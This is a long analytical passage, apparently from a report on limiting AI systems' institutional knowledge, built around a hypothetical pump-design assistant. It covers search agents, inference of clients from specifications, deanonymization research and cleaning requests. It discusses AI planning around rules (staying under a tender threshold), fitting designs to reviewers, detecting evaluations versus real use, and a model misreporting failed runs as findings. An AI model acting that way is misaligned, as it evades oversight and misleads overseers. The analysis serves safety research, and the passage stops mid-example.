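In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock, David Stap and colleagues (2024) separated a grammar book's translated example sentences from its explanations. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples, although the models had appeared to be studying the rules and applying them. The explanations added little, but grammatical information did help with tasks about grammar itself, such as labelling the parts of a word.

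If institutions work the same way, the assistant may learn less from a utility's procurement manual than from a folder of old bids with the decisions attached. A developer who removed only the manual would leave the more informative source in place. The comparison is loose, because translated sentences are what a translator needs to imitate. Whether a particular officer can sign a contract is more like a question about grammar, which the manual should help answer. But talkie's successes with Python also stayed close to the examples, so it seems reasonable to expect models to imitate past cases before they can reason from a rule.

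Examples may matter even more when a concept is not a combination of older ones. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on sums with the digits one to nine, then tested them on sums that included zero. The models had seen the symbol only as the last digit of answers such as 10. They failed with zero, but not when the researchers withheld a different digit instead. Training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved the results substantially, and models that had first learned ordinary English needed about half as many.

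The largest of these models had 124 million parameters, and the models learned from the examples through changes to their weights rather than by reading them in context, so the results are weak evidence about how a current system reads a document. The experiment is useful because it bears on a disagreement about whether learners can acquire concepts more powerful than those they already have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that they cannot, because they could not formulate such a concept as a guess. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that they can, by using placeholders. For example, a child recites "five" before knowing what five is, and the word gains meaning as the child uses it.

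It therefore matters a good deal whether institutional concepts resemble zero. A permit probably does not, since a user manual can explain it in terms that an engineering model already has. Legal authority is less clear. A definition of it has to convey that some people's decisions bind others, and it isn't obvious that a description of pipes, loads and tolerances contains the concepts needed to explain that.

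### Reading a procurement rule

Suppose the pump-design assistant retrieves this rule from the utility's files:

> Purchases above £50,000 shall go to tender, in which the utility publishes its requirements and suppliers submit sealed prices by a fixed date. Only an officer with statutory authority may accept a tender. The successful supplier shall be liable for defects for six years.

| Term | What the rule supplies | What needs another document | Where the definitions could end |
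|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | A procedure for collecting prices | How the utility chooses a winner, and whether the lowest price must win | A comparison of numbers, which the assistant can already do |
| Statutory authority | Some officers have it, and only they can accept a tender | The statute that grants it, and an account of what a statute is | People follow a rule because others enforce it |
| Liability | It falls on the supplier, concerns defects and lasts six years | The contract terms on who pays for which losses | Money owed after a failure, which a court can force the supplier to pay |

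"Tender" is the easiest term because the rule roughly defines it. Without that definition, the assistant might have used a meaning from its training. In engineering text, a tender can be a support boat or the wagon that carries a steam locomotive's water and fuel. "Liability" could be misread in a similar way, since an engineer might call a badly placed valve a liability.

"Statutory authority" requires a longer chain of explanations. The assistant needs to find the statute that lets the utility appoint such officers. It also needs to know that a statute is a text passed by a parliament, and that a parliament is a group of people who make rules for everyone in a territory. Explaining why anyone obeys those rules involves courts and fines. Much of the courts' power comes from more statutes, so the explanation becomes circular.

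The assistant may be able to get past this circle. Dictionary definitions also lead back to one another, but readers can understand them because they already know what some of the words refer to. The assistant could similarly connect the circle to enforcement. When somebody ignores the rule, other people take their money or stop their work, and a model that understands a safety valve might learn this pattern of events.

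The assistant could also stop much earlier and treat "statutory authority" as a placeholder, a property that some officers have and others lack. That would be enough to work out that a proposal has to reach one of those officers. It would not even need the term to notice that a pump priced at £49,000 avoids the tender, because spotting a threshold and staying under it is ordinary design work.

So a system may be able to apply a rule that it barely understands. With only the placeholder, the assistant would not know why the threshold exists, or that many public bodies forbid buyers to split an order to get under it. This may be a problem for developers who worry about systems planning around institutions, because the assistant would not know the reasons for not exploiting the rule.

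### What engineering text already teaches

The example so far assumes that the assistant starts with almost no concepts for institutions. This assumption favors the developer, because ordinary technical writing is full of rules, roles and exchange. Engineering standards state what a manufacturer "shall" do. Pump specifications assign some duties to the purchaser and others to the vendor. Comparisons of two designs over their working lives include prices, energy bills and interest rates.

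Industrial safety manuals describe the permit to work, a document that many plants require before a fitter opens a pump casing. In it, an authorised person confirms that somebody has isolated the machine and sets out what the fitter may do. The permit expires, and the issuer can withdraw it. An assistant that has read about this procedure already has a working idea of a permit, an office with the power to grant one, and a refusal that stops a job. A developer could remove the manuals from the training data, but the assistant would then design pumps without knowing how people maintain them safely.

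Models learn similar lessons from scientific papers. The publishing process resembles a tender, in that authors submit work by a deadline, reviewers judge it against criteria, and an editor accepts or rejects it. Patents describe inventors, owners and exclusive rights, and a paper's acknowledgements record who paid for the work.

Knowing about permits to work doesn't tell the assistant how a water regulator behaves. A foreman withholds a permit to work to protect a fitter from injury, but a ministry may withhold a licence to protect a budget or a minister. The assistant could attribute the wrong reasons to the regulator, or expect it to be as consistent as a safety procedure. But Cohen and Levinthal's argument requires only related prior knowledge, and a permit to work is closely related to an abstraction licence. The assistant would probably recognise that the licence matters and understand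 most of its terms, then refine its understanding as it read more documents.

Researchers could measure how much a lack of institutional training slows a model's learning about institutions at runtime. They would train one model on engineering text alone and an otherwise identical model on both engineering and institutional text, then give both the same procurement code and ask each for a purchasing plan. They could then add a glossary, the statute and a set of past decisions, one at a time, and record how many documents the first model needed to match the second.

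## What AI agents can find out about organisations and infrastructure by searching

In the experiment just described, researchers would choose the documents and hand them over one at a time, whereas an assistant with web access chooses its own. Such an assistant, called a search agent, decides what to search for, reads the results, and uses them to decide what to search for next.

### The search loop

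The retrieval pipeline in the customs-law test searched once per question, but a search agent may search hundreds of times using simple tools. In one web-research test, *HybridResearcher* (2026) gave agents five tools for searching the web, opening a page, extracting the text of a PDF, reading saved files, and submitting the answer, which ends the session.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Decision*, describe the loop as a series of choices:

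next action ~ π(task, earlier actions and their results)

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The model's weights largely determine this policy. At the first step the agent has no earlier results, so it can use only its training and the task. From the second step it can also use what it has read. A lack of institutional knowledge should therefore matter most at the start of a search.

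Huang and colleagues divide the loop into six decisions. The table below regroups these slightly and applies them to the pump-design assistant. An engineer has asked the assistant to plan a replacement that the utility can finish by spring.

| Step | What the assistant has to do | What prior institutional knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a gap | Realise that it doesn't know who must agree to the work | The idea that anybody must agree |
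| Write a query | Put the missing information into words | Terms that officials use, such as "abstraction licence" |
| Choose sources | Decide where to look | Awareness that company registers and regulators' filings exist |
| Read | Extract the relevant rule | The concepts behind the rule |
| Cross-check | Decide which of two conflicting pages to trust | A sense that signed minutes outrank a press release |
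| Stop | Judge that the answer is complete | Awareness that budget approval and a licence are separate hurdles |

A search engine partly makes up for an agent's lack of prior knowledge. An agent that has never heard of a company register can still type a plain question and get a page from one, because the engine's ranking reflects what other people found useful. The page also contains official terms the agent can use in its next query, so clumsy first queries may slow it down without stopping it.

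Gaps in an agent's knowledge are harder to fill when the agent doesn't notice them. Huang and colleagues separate recognising uncertainty from deciding whether a search is worthwhile. An assistant that doesn't know a purchase might need approval won't be uncertain about it. It might find a suitable pump, check the delivery time and stop, unless a page it read for another reason mentioned an approval committee.

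Cross-checking also depends on background knowledge. Huang and colleagues distinguish three judgements: whether a passage supports a claim, whether the evidence collected is sufficient, and whether the source is reliable. A model could make the first judgement by comparing two texts, but the other two require some idea of who wrote the page, what they had reason to leave out, and what a full answer would contain.

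Developers increasingly train models to search, and this training could teach a model about institutions. Some methods reward the model only when its final answer is correct, so it learns which queries and sources tend to lead to correct answers. If the practice questions concern companies, the model will probably learn that company filings are worth reading. A developer could restrict practice to engineering questions, but skill at searching a database of pump curves might not transfer to a land registry. Good query habits can depend on the particular search engine, and Huang and colleagues list adapting to unfamiliar search environments as an open problem.

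### Finding obscure facts on the web

BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025, is the usual measure of how well AI agents do web research. *CAFE* (2026) describes its questions as having short answers that require persistent browsing through scattered, connected evidence. OpenAI had people who wrote such questions try to answer one another's questions without AI help. They had two hours for each question and gave up on about 70% of them.

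AI agents now answer about nine in ten questions. The scores below come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, R&D World (2026), and Steel.dev, which collects published results.

| System | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | June 2026 | 88.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents together | June 2026 | 93.3% |
| Kimi K3, with downloadable weights | July 2026 | 91.2% |
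| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents together | July 2026 | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |
| AREX-2, with downloadable weights | September 2026 | 84.0% |

Most of these figures come from the developers, but OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, got a similar result for Claude Opus 5. It measured 89.0% with up to 25 rounds of searching, against 90.8% in OpenAI's comparison.

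AREX-2 matters most for domain-restricted systems because it has only 27 billion parameters. It may take up to 1,500 steps on a question. Model size is therefore not much of a barrier if the model is trained to search and allowed many steps. Without both, small models do badly. *CAFE* tested an older 7-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant that replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents. The model answered 4.4% of the questions correctly, or 7.7% after training.

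BrowseComp is an imperfect guide to how well agents can research organisations. Each of its questions is based on a fact already known to be on the web, and an agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question. Someone who asks who really decides a utility's spending has no such clues and cannot be sure that an answer exists online.

### Researching companies

*Finance Agent Benchmark* is closer to institutional research. Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) consulted experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms to choose its nine kinds of task. The agents had to answer questions from recent company filings, using Google and EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public archive. The best model in August 2025, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly.

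Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the current version of the benchmark in November 2026, with 69.5%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 60.8%, although it is one of the strongest models overall. The tasks have changed since 2025, so the difference between 46.8% and 69.5% is only a rough measure of progress. The leaderboard does not compare the models with human analysts.

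The top twenty models all score within seven points of each other, and one that costs about six cents per question scored 63.8%. General ability evidently doesn't explain the differences between them. Some of the remaining errors may come from difficulties that all models share, or from questions on which experts would disagree.

The benchmark also settles one of the agent's hardest choices, where to look, by supplying a tool for searching EDGAR. The tool indicates that companies file reports with a regulator and that the reports are worth reading. Even an assistant with no training about institutions would get this hint from it.

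Longer tasks expose weaknesses in agents' judgement. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) covers 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task comes with about 19 files, so the agent has to choose among documents it has been given. Experts wrote an average of 84 criteria per task. The best of 22 set-ups, which used GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of them, though the differences among the top four were not statistically significant. Leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, and they failed to act on evidence they had found that should have affected the decision.

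The second of these errors suggests that an agent can look up a rule and still fail to plan around it, even when it has every relevant concept. For example, an agent might find the clause that caps a station manager's spending, quote it in the report, and still recommend a pump that costs more than the cap.

The research institute Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the criteria, and that models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on open-ended work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the full standard in November either. Most of the tasks don't concern other organisations, but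 research on an unfamiliar organisation is similarly open-ended.

### Research on organisations and infrastructure from open sources

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, provides one of the few real cases of an agent researching organisations. Collecting the more than 1,000 disclosures it requires takes months of expert time. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), its team built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to test whether AI could do this reliably. The agent read web pages and technical PDFs and reported which indicators each company met.

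The team didn't let the agent decide or propose any published score. Human experts set the scores and checked them in several ways, including by contacting the companies. Newer models would probably be better at finding the documents, but this would not replace the companies' replies, because some questions about an organisation can only be settled by asking it.

There is less evidence on infrastructure. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) surveyed ten years of research on operating and maintaining critical infrastructure. An AI screening agent and further checks narrowed roughly 2,000 candidate papers to 1,223, covering 13 of the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical. The queries contained only technical terms for equipment and plant, which a domain-restricted system would know, and these were enough to find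 a large literature on how people run infrastructure. But research papers mostly describe methods and typical plants, so they are a poor source on who manages a particular station this year.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys how intelligence analysts have used language models on public material. It describes early systems that handled single steps, such as sorting documents or summarising reports, within a process that people ran. One downloadable model scored 0.90 out of 1 at sorting. The survey also describes a systematic failure to pick out the names of actors and technical details, which investigators need most. These results come from older models and concern cyber threats, so they are weak evidence about what a current agent could learn about an organisation such as a water board.

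No published study appears to have measured how accurately an AI agent can describe an infrastructure operator from public sources, or compared an agent with a human researcher on that task. Tests on government are also lacking. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) screened the research literature for agent benchmarks and concluded that they do not meet public sector requirements. The evidence is limited geographically too. EDGAR covers companies that file in the United States, and *DailyReport* (2026) notes that LiveResearchBench, a test built around everyday user requests, largely centres on the United States. Agents would probably do worse where registers are offline or charge for access.

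### What public records hold and what they leave out

Public sources cover formal matters well, largely because laws require organisations to publish them. Companies have to register their directors and often their owners. Public utilities publish procurement rules, budgets and investment plans, and their boards keep minutes. The pump-design assistant could usually find out who owns the station, who may sign a contract, the price at which a purchase must go to tender, and when the utility plans to replace its pumps.

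Some archives also show how officials apply the rules. *FilingLoop* (2026) built a benchmark from EDGAR's records of companies preparing to sell shares to the public. The archive holds the companies' filings, letters from SEC staff questioning those filings, the companies' replies and the amended versions. The researchers extracted 3,012 reviewer comments from the records of 96 companies. The project uses the exchanges to improve agents that play the reviewer and the filing company.

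Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that fit their work to their reviewers applies to an agent that has read thousands of reviewers' comments. The agent can learn what reviewers tend to question and which replies satisfied them, without any insight into individual people.

Informal authority rarely appears in written records. A utility's scheme of delegation may state that the finance director approves large purchases, while staff know that the director signs whatever the chief engineer recommends. An agent might suspect this if it read the minutes of many meetings and noticed that the committee had never refused the engineer's proposals. But the same pattern would appear if the engineer made only good proposals, or withdrew the weak ones before the meeting.

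Searching also reveals little about the current state of operations. An investment plan describes what a utility meant to do when it wrote the plan, and accounts appear months after the year they cover. Operators keep records of whether a pump is working today, whether there is a spare, and who is covering for a manager on leave in internal systems, sometimes for security reasons. An agent that relied on the web might combine a three-year-old plan with last month's news and confidently give an outdated description of a station.

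Trust between people leaves even fewer traces. A regulator may have stopped believing a utility's forecasts after two bad summers, or a contractor may get the benefit of the doubt because a project manager used to work there. People seldom write this down, and when they do, it is usually in private messages.

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow and several universities, reflects this division. In its 100 tasks, an agent must give advice that a business might want, such as how to change its product plans to comply with a standard. The agent needs both the standard, which is on the public web, and the plans, which are in the company's private files. A pump-design assistant connected to a utility's files and email would likewise have much of the information that the web lacks.

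A good researcher also has to recognise when the available sources don't contain the answer. *Web$hell* (2026) describes DeepWeb-Bench, a benchmark in which agents compare eight entities on eight measures, and the grading rules specify where the agent should report that information is unavailable. Agents may find this hard. In one of the Epoch AI tasks, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs returned no answer, and it then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An agent researching a utility could make a similar mistake if it failed to find an approval rule and concluded that no approval was needed.

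These limits only partly reassure developers who worry about a system planning around institutions. An agent confined to public sources would probably be better at exploiting rules than at exploiting people. It could learn enough from the formal record to keep a purchase below a tender threshold, but the record would help it much less in persuading a particular official, which depends more on trust and informal standing.

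### Agents that already knew the web

As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading agents in these tests all learned from very broad collections of web text. Before their first query, they already knew that companies file accounts, regulators publish decisions and subsidiaries have parents. They may also have remembered some of the answers. Their success shows what a searcher who already understands institutions can find in public sources, but it can't show what an agent without institutional concepts would find.

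The financial benchmarks provided a search tool for filings or a folder of documents, and *FilingLoop* uses a fixed set of permitted records. Even the trained agents did not have to show that they could find these sources themselves. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well agents choose sources, which is one of the steps where a restricted system should struggle most.

Testing an existing filtered model on web research would not settle the matter. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are about the same size as the ordinary model in the *CAFE* experiment, and that model answered fewer than one question in twelve. If a filtered model also failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked the concepts or searched badly. AREX-2's results suggest that a model of around 27 billion parameters, trained to search, would be large enough for a fair comparison. The comparison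 would also require a matching model trained without institutional text.

The closest evidence on missing knowledge is the test of new Korean words, where web search helped models a great deal. But the researchers told those models which word to look up. The pump-design assistant would have to discover that there was something to look up, unless the person giving it the task had already mentioned it.

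## What task descriptions and user instructions give away

People who ask an AI system for a design usually reveal a lot about their organisation without meaning to, because the design has to suit their circumstances. A pump, for example, has to fit a site, a power supply and a budget. The system can learn these details even if its developer blocks web search, because it has to read the requests it takes.

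### A pump specification, line by line

Suppose an engineer sends the pump-design assistant this request:

> - Replacement duty pump for Mill Lane, 120 litres per second at 35 metres of head.
> - Installed cost no more than £48,000, excluding VAT.
> - Motor supply 400 V, three-phase, 50 Hz.
> - Pump to comply with BS EN 809 and pass acceptance tests to ISO 9906.
> - Delivery to site by 20 March.
> - Supplier to repair defects free of charge for 24 months after handover.
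> - Send the data sheet to R. Marsh, Head of Capital Delivery, for approval.

| Line | What it states | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A price ceiling in pounds, before tax | The client is probably British, and some rule may apply at £50,000 |
| Motor supply | A voltage and a frequency | The site is probably not in North America, where the grid runs at 60 Hz |
| Standards | Two documents the pump must satisfy | "BS EN" marks the British edition of a European standard, while an ISO number is international and narrows things down very little |
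| Delivery | A date | The client's financial year may end on 31 March |
| Warranty | The supplier repairs defects for two years | Buyer and supplier are separate parties, and somebody can hold the supplier to the promise |
| Approval | A name and a job title | One person can refuse the design, and the client manages capital spending separately from running costs |

The cost line is the most useful for planning around the institution. If the utility has to put purchases above £50,000 out to tender, a ceiling of £48,000 is weak evidence of that threshold on its own, since £48,000 could also be what was left in the budget.

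### Measuring the leak in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a specification reveals. Let Z be an unknown fact about the institution, such as the jurisdiction it operates in, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(Z) is the reader's uncertainty about Z in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the specification. The information that S carries about Z is the difference:

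I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

Suppose there are 64 equally likely jurisdictions, so H(Z) = log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the cited standard applies in only one of them, no uncertainty remains and the line gives 6 bits. If four jurisdictions share the standard, log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the line gives 4 bits. I(S;Z) is an average over all the specifications the client might have sent, so each figure equals I(S;Z) if we assume that every possible standard would leave the same number of jurisdictions.

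The lines reveal overlapping information, which makes leaks hard to remove one at a time. If the pound sign alone narrows the field to four jurisdictions, deleting the standard number removes only two of the six bits. The lines can also reveal more together than any one does alone. In a jurisdiction with 16 water utilities, identifying the client would take another 4 bits, which a system could get by looking up R. Marsh's name.

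This calculation assumes that the reader already has a list of jurisdictions and a probability for each. A system with no hypotheses about Z can't use the six bits until it forms some. An assistant without the concept of a jurisdiction would see "BS EN" only as letters that tend to appear near "50 Hz". The missing concept may only delay the leak, because the assistant can infer the jurisdiction if it later reads that national bodies publish standards and still has the specification in its context or memory.

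Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, masked personal identifiers in biographies, court rulings and clinical notes. Their software then retrieved related passages from a collection of background documents, and a model used them to guess what each mask hid. The model recovered as many as 80% of the masked pieces of text, and its accuracy rose with the amount of background knowledge available.

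### Requests that would reveal nothing

The AI safety researcher davidad argued that a developer could stop a specialised system from learning particular facts about human psychology or virology by training it only on inputs that would be just as likely if different minds had built it. As an example, davidad suggested octopus-like minds made of organosilicon, living in a universe where atoms obey the superseded Bohr model. The same criterion applies to requests at runtime. If an input is equally likely in every world under consideration, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between those worlds unchanged, so the input gives no information about which world is the real one (I(S;Z) = 0).

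Go passes when a system learns by playing against itself. davidad suggested a more useful but riskier example, a simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects. In pump design, a request for the blade shape that wastes the least energy might pass if it described the operating conditions only with randomly chosen ratios that have no units. A request that mentions steel fails because steel's properties depend on real atoms.

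But an AI system can't infer from steel who pays for the pump, so the criterion is stricter than a developer needs for withholding institutional knowledge. A weaker version would allow any input that would be just as likely if people organised their water supply completely differently. It would allow the strength of steel and the viscosity of water, but exclude the 50 Hz supply, the standard number, the price and the delivery date. It would even exclude the diameter of the connecting pipe if a committee chose the standard sizes.

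A critic in one forum discussion argued that very little real engineering would pass. Designing a faster computer chip requires detailed knowledge of existing factories and available tools, so at best a few narrow parts of the work would look the same in another universe. Choosing a pump that this utility can install by March would fail for the same reason, although the blade calculation could pass. davidad acknowledged a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and didn't expect developers to meet the criterion by default.

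davidad also wanted the system to run without a clock, a network connection or a source of randomness, so that it could learn only from its inputs. Commenters replied that rounding errors might still reveal something about the hardware, and that cosmic rays flip bits in memory. On the figures davidad cited, memory suffers at most 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training a model the size of GPT-3 takes up to 3 million device-hours, which works out at 0.06 expected faults. For a system that reads ordinary requests, a delivery date is a far bigger leak.

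### How much a capable reasoner could extract

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a capable reasoner needs very little data. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Over about seven weeks they deliver 4,194,304 bits, which form a single frame of a picture, and further frames follow at ten-year intervals. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, uses the frames to work out the physics of the senders' universe and later the senders' psychology. It then persuades the senders to give it internet access. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

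Yudkowsky accepts one theoretical limit, that an additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit does not protect a specification, because 14 bits are enough to pick out one utility among 16,384, and the pump request is several hundred characters long. He also notes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it is completely uncorrelated, which is why davidad's criterion would work even against a perfect reasoner.

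One objection is that the ideal reasoner behind Yudkowsky's limit would need infinite computing power, because it considers every computable hypothesis, weighted by simplicity. The people in the story also get ten years to study each frame. Yudkowsky would bet that no real system will come close to the ideal, though he doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence.

Ambiguity is a more practical obstacle. In 2023, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that many theories fit the same few video frames of a falling apple. The apple would fall the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything. More frames soon stop helping because they repeat what the earlier ones showed. Physicists separated the theories with experiments designed to isolate one variable at a time. titotal then revealed that the article's pictures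 of an apple and some grass were computer-generated, so no law of gravity had produced them.

The delivery date in the pump request is ambiguous in the same way. The engineer might have chosen 20 March because of the financial year, the flood season or a contractor's holiday, and the assistant can't tell which by thinking harder about the date. Unlike a webcam, though, it can run an experiment by asking whether April would do. If the engineer replies that the funding lapses at the end of March, the financial year is the likely reason.

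In 2022, readers of a forum competed to decode a file presented as an alien message. They had two weeks but needed only two days. The organiser later regretted storing the numbers in the standard format of human computers, which one reader had recognised. The contest is some evidence that much can be inferred from unfamiliar data, but it also shows how much a correct first hypothesis helps.

### What models infer from ordinary text

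Language models have been good at this kind of inference for several years. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the text of real Reddit profiles and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best result was 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Models could still infer personal attributes from anonymised text.

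Models with web search can then identify the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their real identities. Working from summaries of their posts with names, handles and other direct identifiers removed, an agent correctly identified 226 of them, and 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers caution that these users were easier to find than most, since they had never tried to hide. The agent also correctly named 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, as far as the researchers could verify.

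A requirement can also reveal the reason behind it. Someone who asks a hotel for a refrigerator to hold medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast has probably disclosed diabetes. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants leave such clues when they write messages for a user. Each assistant answered a routine request about travel, meals or scheduling, with access to a memory file that included records pointing to one sensitive attribute. A separate model read only the request and the reply, then guessed the attribute.

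When instructed to protect privacy, three leading models named the attribute in under 1% of cases. But the reader could still infer it in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, after subtracting its rate of correct guesses when the memory held no such records. These rates overstate how often a single message leaks the attribute, because Huang and colleagues counted a case as a leak if any of three guesses about any of five replies was right. Engineering specifications could leak information in the same way. A limit on pump noise after ten at night suggests that neighbours have complained, even if the specification never mentions them.

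The closest evidence on organisations comes from finance, where researchers mask company names so that a model can't use what it learned about them in training. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies. Three commercial models then picked the right company from four in the same sector 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. Identifying one of four equally likely companies takes 2 bits of information, and a guess that is right 74% of the time supplies about 0.76 of a bit if the errors are evenly spread.

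An open-weights model in the same test scored only 32%, so the clues were little use to a model that couldn't connect them to a company. The commercial models' training data probably included a great deal about these firms. A domain-restricted system would be more like the open-weights model until it had a search tool. No published study appears to have measured how much an engineering specification reveals about the client who wrote it.

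### Telling a test from a real request

A request can also reveal whether anyone will use the answer. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit of a transit-design system is less reassuring if the system can tell that the test city is invented, because the system might behave differently for a real city.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Within each of the three proprietary families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, where the highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on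 records of agents at work.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the matter unprompted or whether they act on the answer. Some of the clues are also unrelated to the person making the request. For records of real use, which model produced the record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. But several of the questions Li and colleagues asked the models would apply just as well to a specification, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like.

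A model may also register the difference between test and deployment prompts without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate the two kinds of prompt, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' ability to distinguish them grows with model size along a power law. A domain-restricted system might lack the concept of an evaluation, but it could still learn that requests with round numbers and no site name differ from the others.

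### Cleaning a specification

An engineer, or a separate model that knows about institutions, could rewrite each request before the design model sees it. Removing names is the easiest step. Converting units takes more care, because 35 metres becomes 114.8 feet, and the design model could infer from such an odd figure that the client works in metres. Rounding it to 115 feet hides this and barely changes the design. The other lines need to be restated as physical limits.

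| Original line | Physical restatement | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| £48,000 ceiling | Use only the materials and motor sizes on a supplied list | Spend more on the blades to save on the motor |
| 400 V, 50 Hz | Shaft speed between 1,400 and 1,800 revolutions per minute | Shape the blades for the exact speed |
| BS EN 809 and ISO 9906 | The clearances, temperature limits and test tolerances they contain | Confirm that the design complies |
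| Delivery by 20 March | Use only castings on a supplied list | Suggest a better casting that takes longer to make |
| 24-month warranty | Bearings that last at least 17,520 hours | Weigh the cost of repairs against the purchase price |
| Named approver | None | Adapt the data sheet to the approver |

The loss in the last row is deliberate, because the developer wants to avoid a design that fits its reviewer. The other losses make the pump worse or leave more work for the engineer. The restated limits can also give away information. A designer would rather have an exact shaft speed, such as 1,480 revolutions per minute, but that figure suggests a 50 Hz supply, since an ordinary motor doesn't run at that speed on 60 Hz. The bearing life of 17,520 hours is exactly two years of continuous running, which looks more like a contract term than a physical limit.

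*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well cleaning hides a firm's identity and how much useful information it removes, using transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their company's results. After standard software replaced names, numbers and places with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could still name 66.88% of the firms. In a more thorough procedure, one model masked the text and another tried to identify the firm and the date. If the second model succeeded, the first paraphrased the text and the second tried again, for up to three rounds. This lowered the share of firms identified to 9.04%. A current model with web search would probably identify more.

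To measure how much useful information was lost, Wu and colleagues had a model read each transcript and estimate the risk that the firm's credit rating would fall. With the original text, a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's estimate went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade, compared with 4.7 points for the masked text and 4.9 for the paraphrased text. Paraphrasing therefore gave much more protection than masking without making the text any less useful. Most of the lost information was in numbers and the names of people and organisations. Removing these also changed how the model judged some of the remaining passages, just as the meaning of a plan to cut 10,000 jobs depends on whether the firm is a failing retailer or a profitable technology company.

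Cleaning the text harms performance less when the task needs less detail. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Chile, William Mullins of UC San Diego describes applying a similar procedure to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Models could then identify the company only at the rate of chance, but their judgement of whether the news was good or bad still agreed with the original more than 90% of the time. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests AI trading agents. When the market data was disguised, the strongest of ten models included the right stock among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time, which was close to chance. That task was harder than choosing from four companies, so the two results don't conflict.

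A financial researcher can mask numbers that a pump designer has to leave in the request. The flow rate is one of them, and it could reveal the size of the town, since 120 litres per second, pumped all day, would supply about 70,000 people at 150 litres each. The engineer would also have to price the finished design, because the cleaned request contained no budget. If the design was too expensive and the engineer asked for a cheaper one, that request would reveal that there was a budget.

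## How a long-running system learns institutions from results

When a utility asks an assistant for a cheaper design, the assistant learns only that one design cost too much. If it works for the same utility for a year, it will receive many such replies and can use them to infer a spending limit that nobody stated.

The assistant learns from them in a loop. It submits a design, observes the result, revises its guess about the rule, and uses the new guess to choose the next design. The result could be an approval, a refusal, a score or a delay. Bayes' rule describes the revision:

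P(rule | result) ∝ P(result | rule) × P(rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each possible rule gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the result. A language model rarely does this calculation explicitly, but the calculation shows how much a perfect learner could infer from a given number of results.

### Finding a budget limit in ten requests

Suppose the utility approves every pump that costs no more than a fixed limit and refuses the rest. The limit is a multiple of £100 between £100 and £102,400, so there are 1,024 possible values. The assistant knows what each of its designs costs but has no idea which value is the right one. If the limit is £50,000, an efficient search goes like this:

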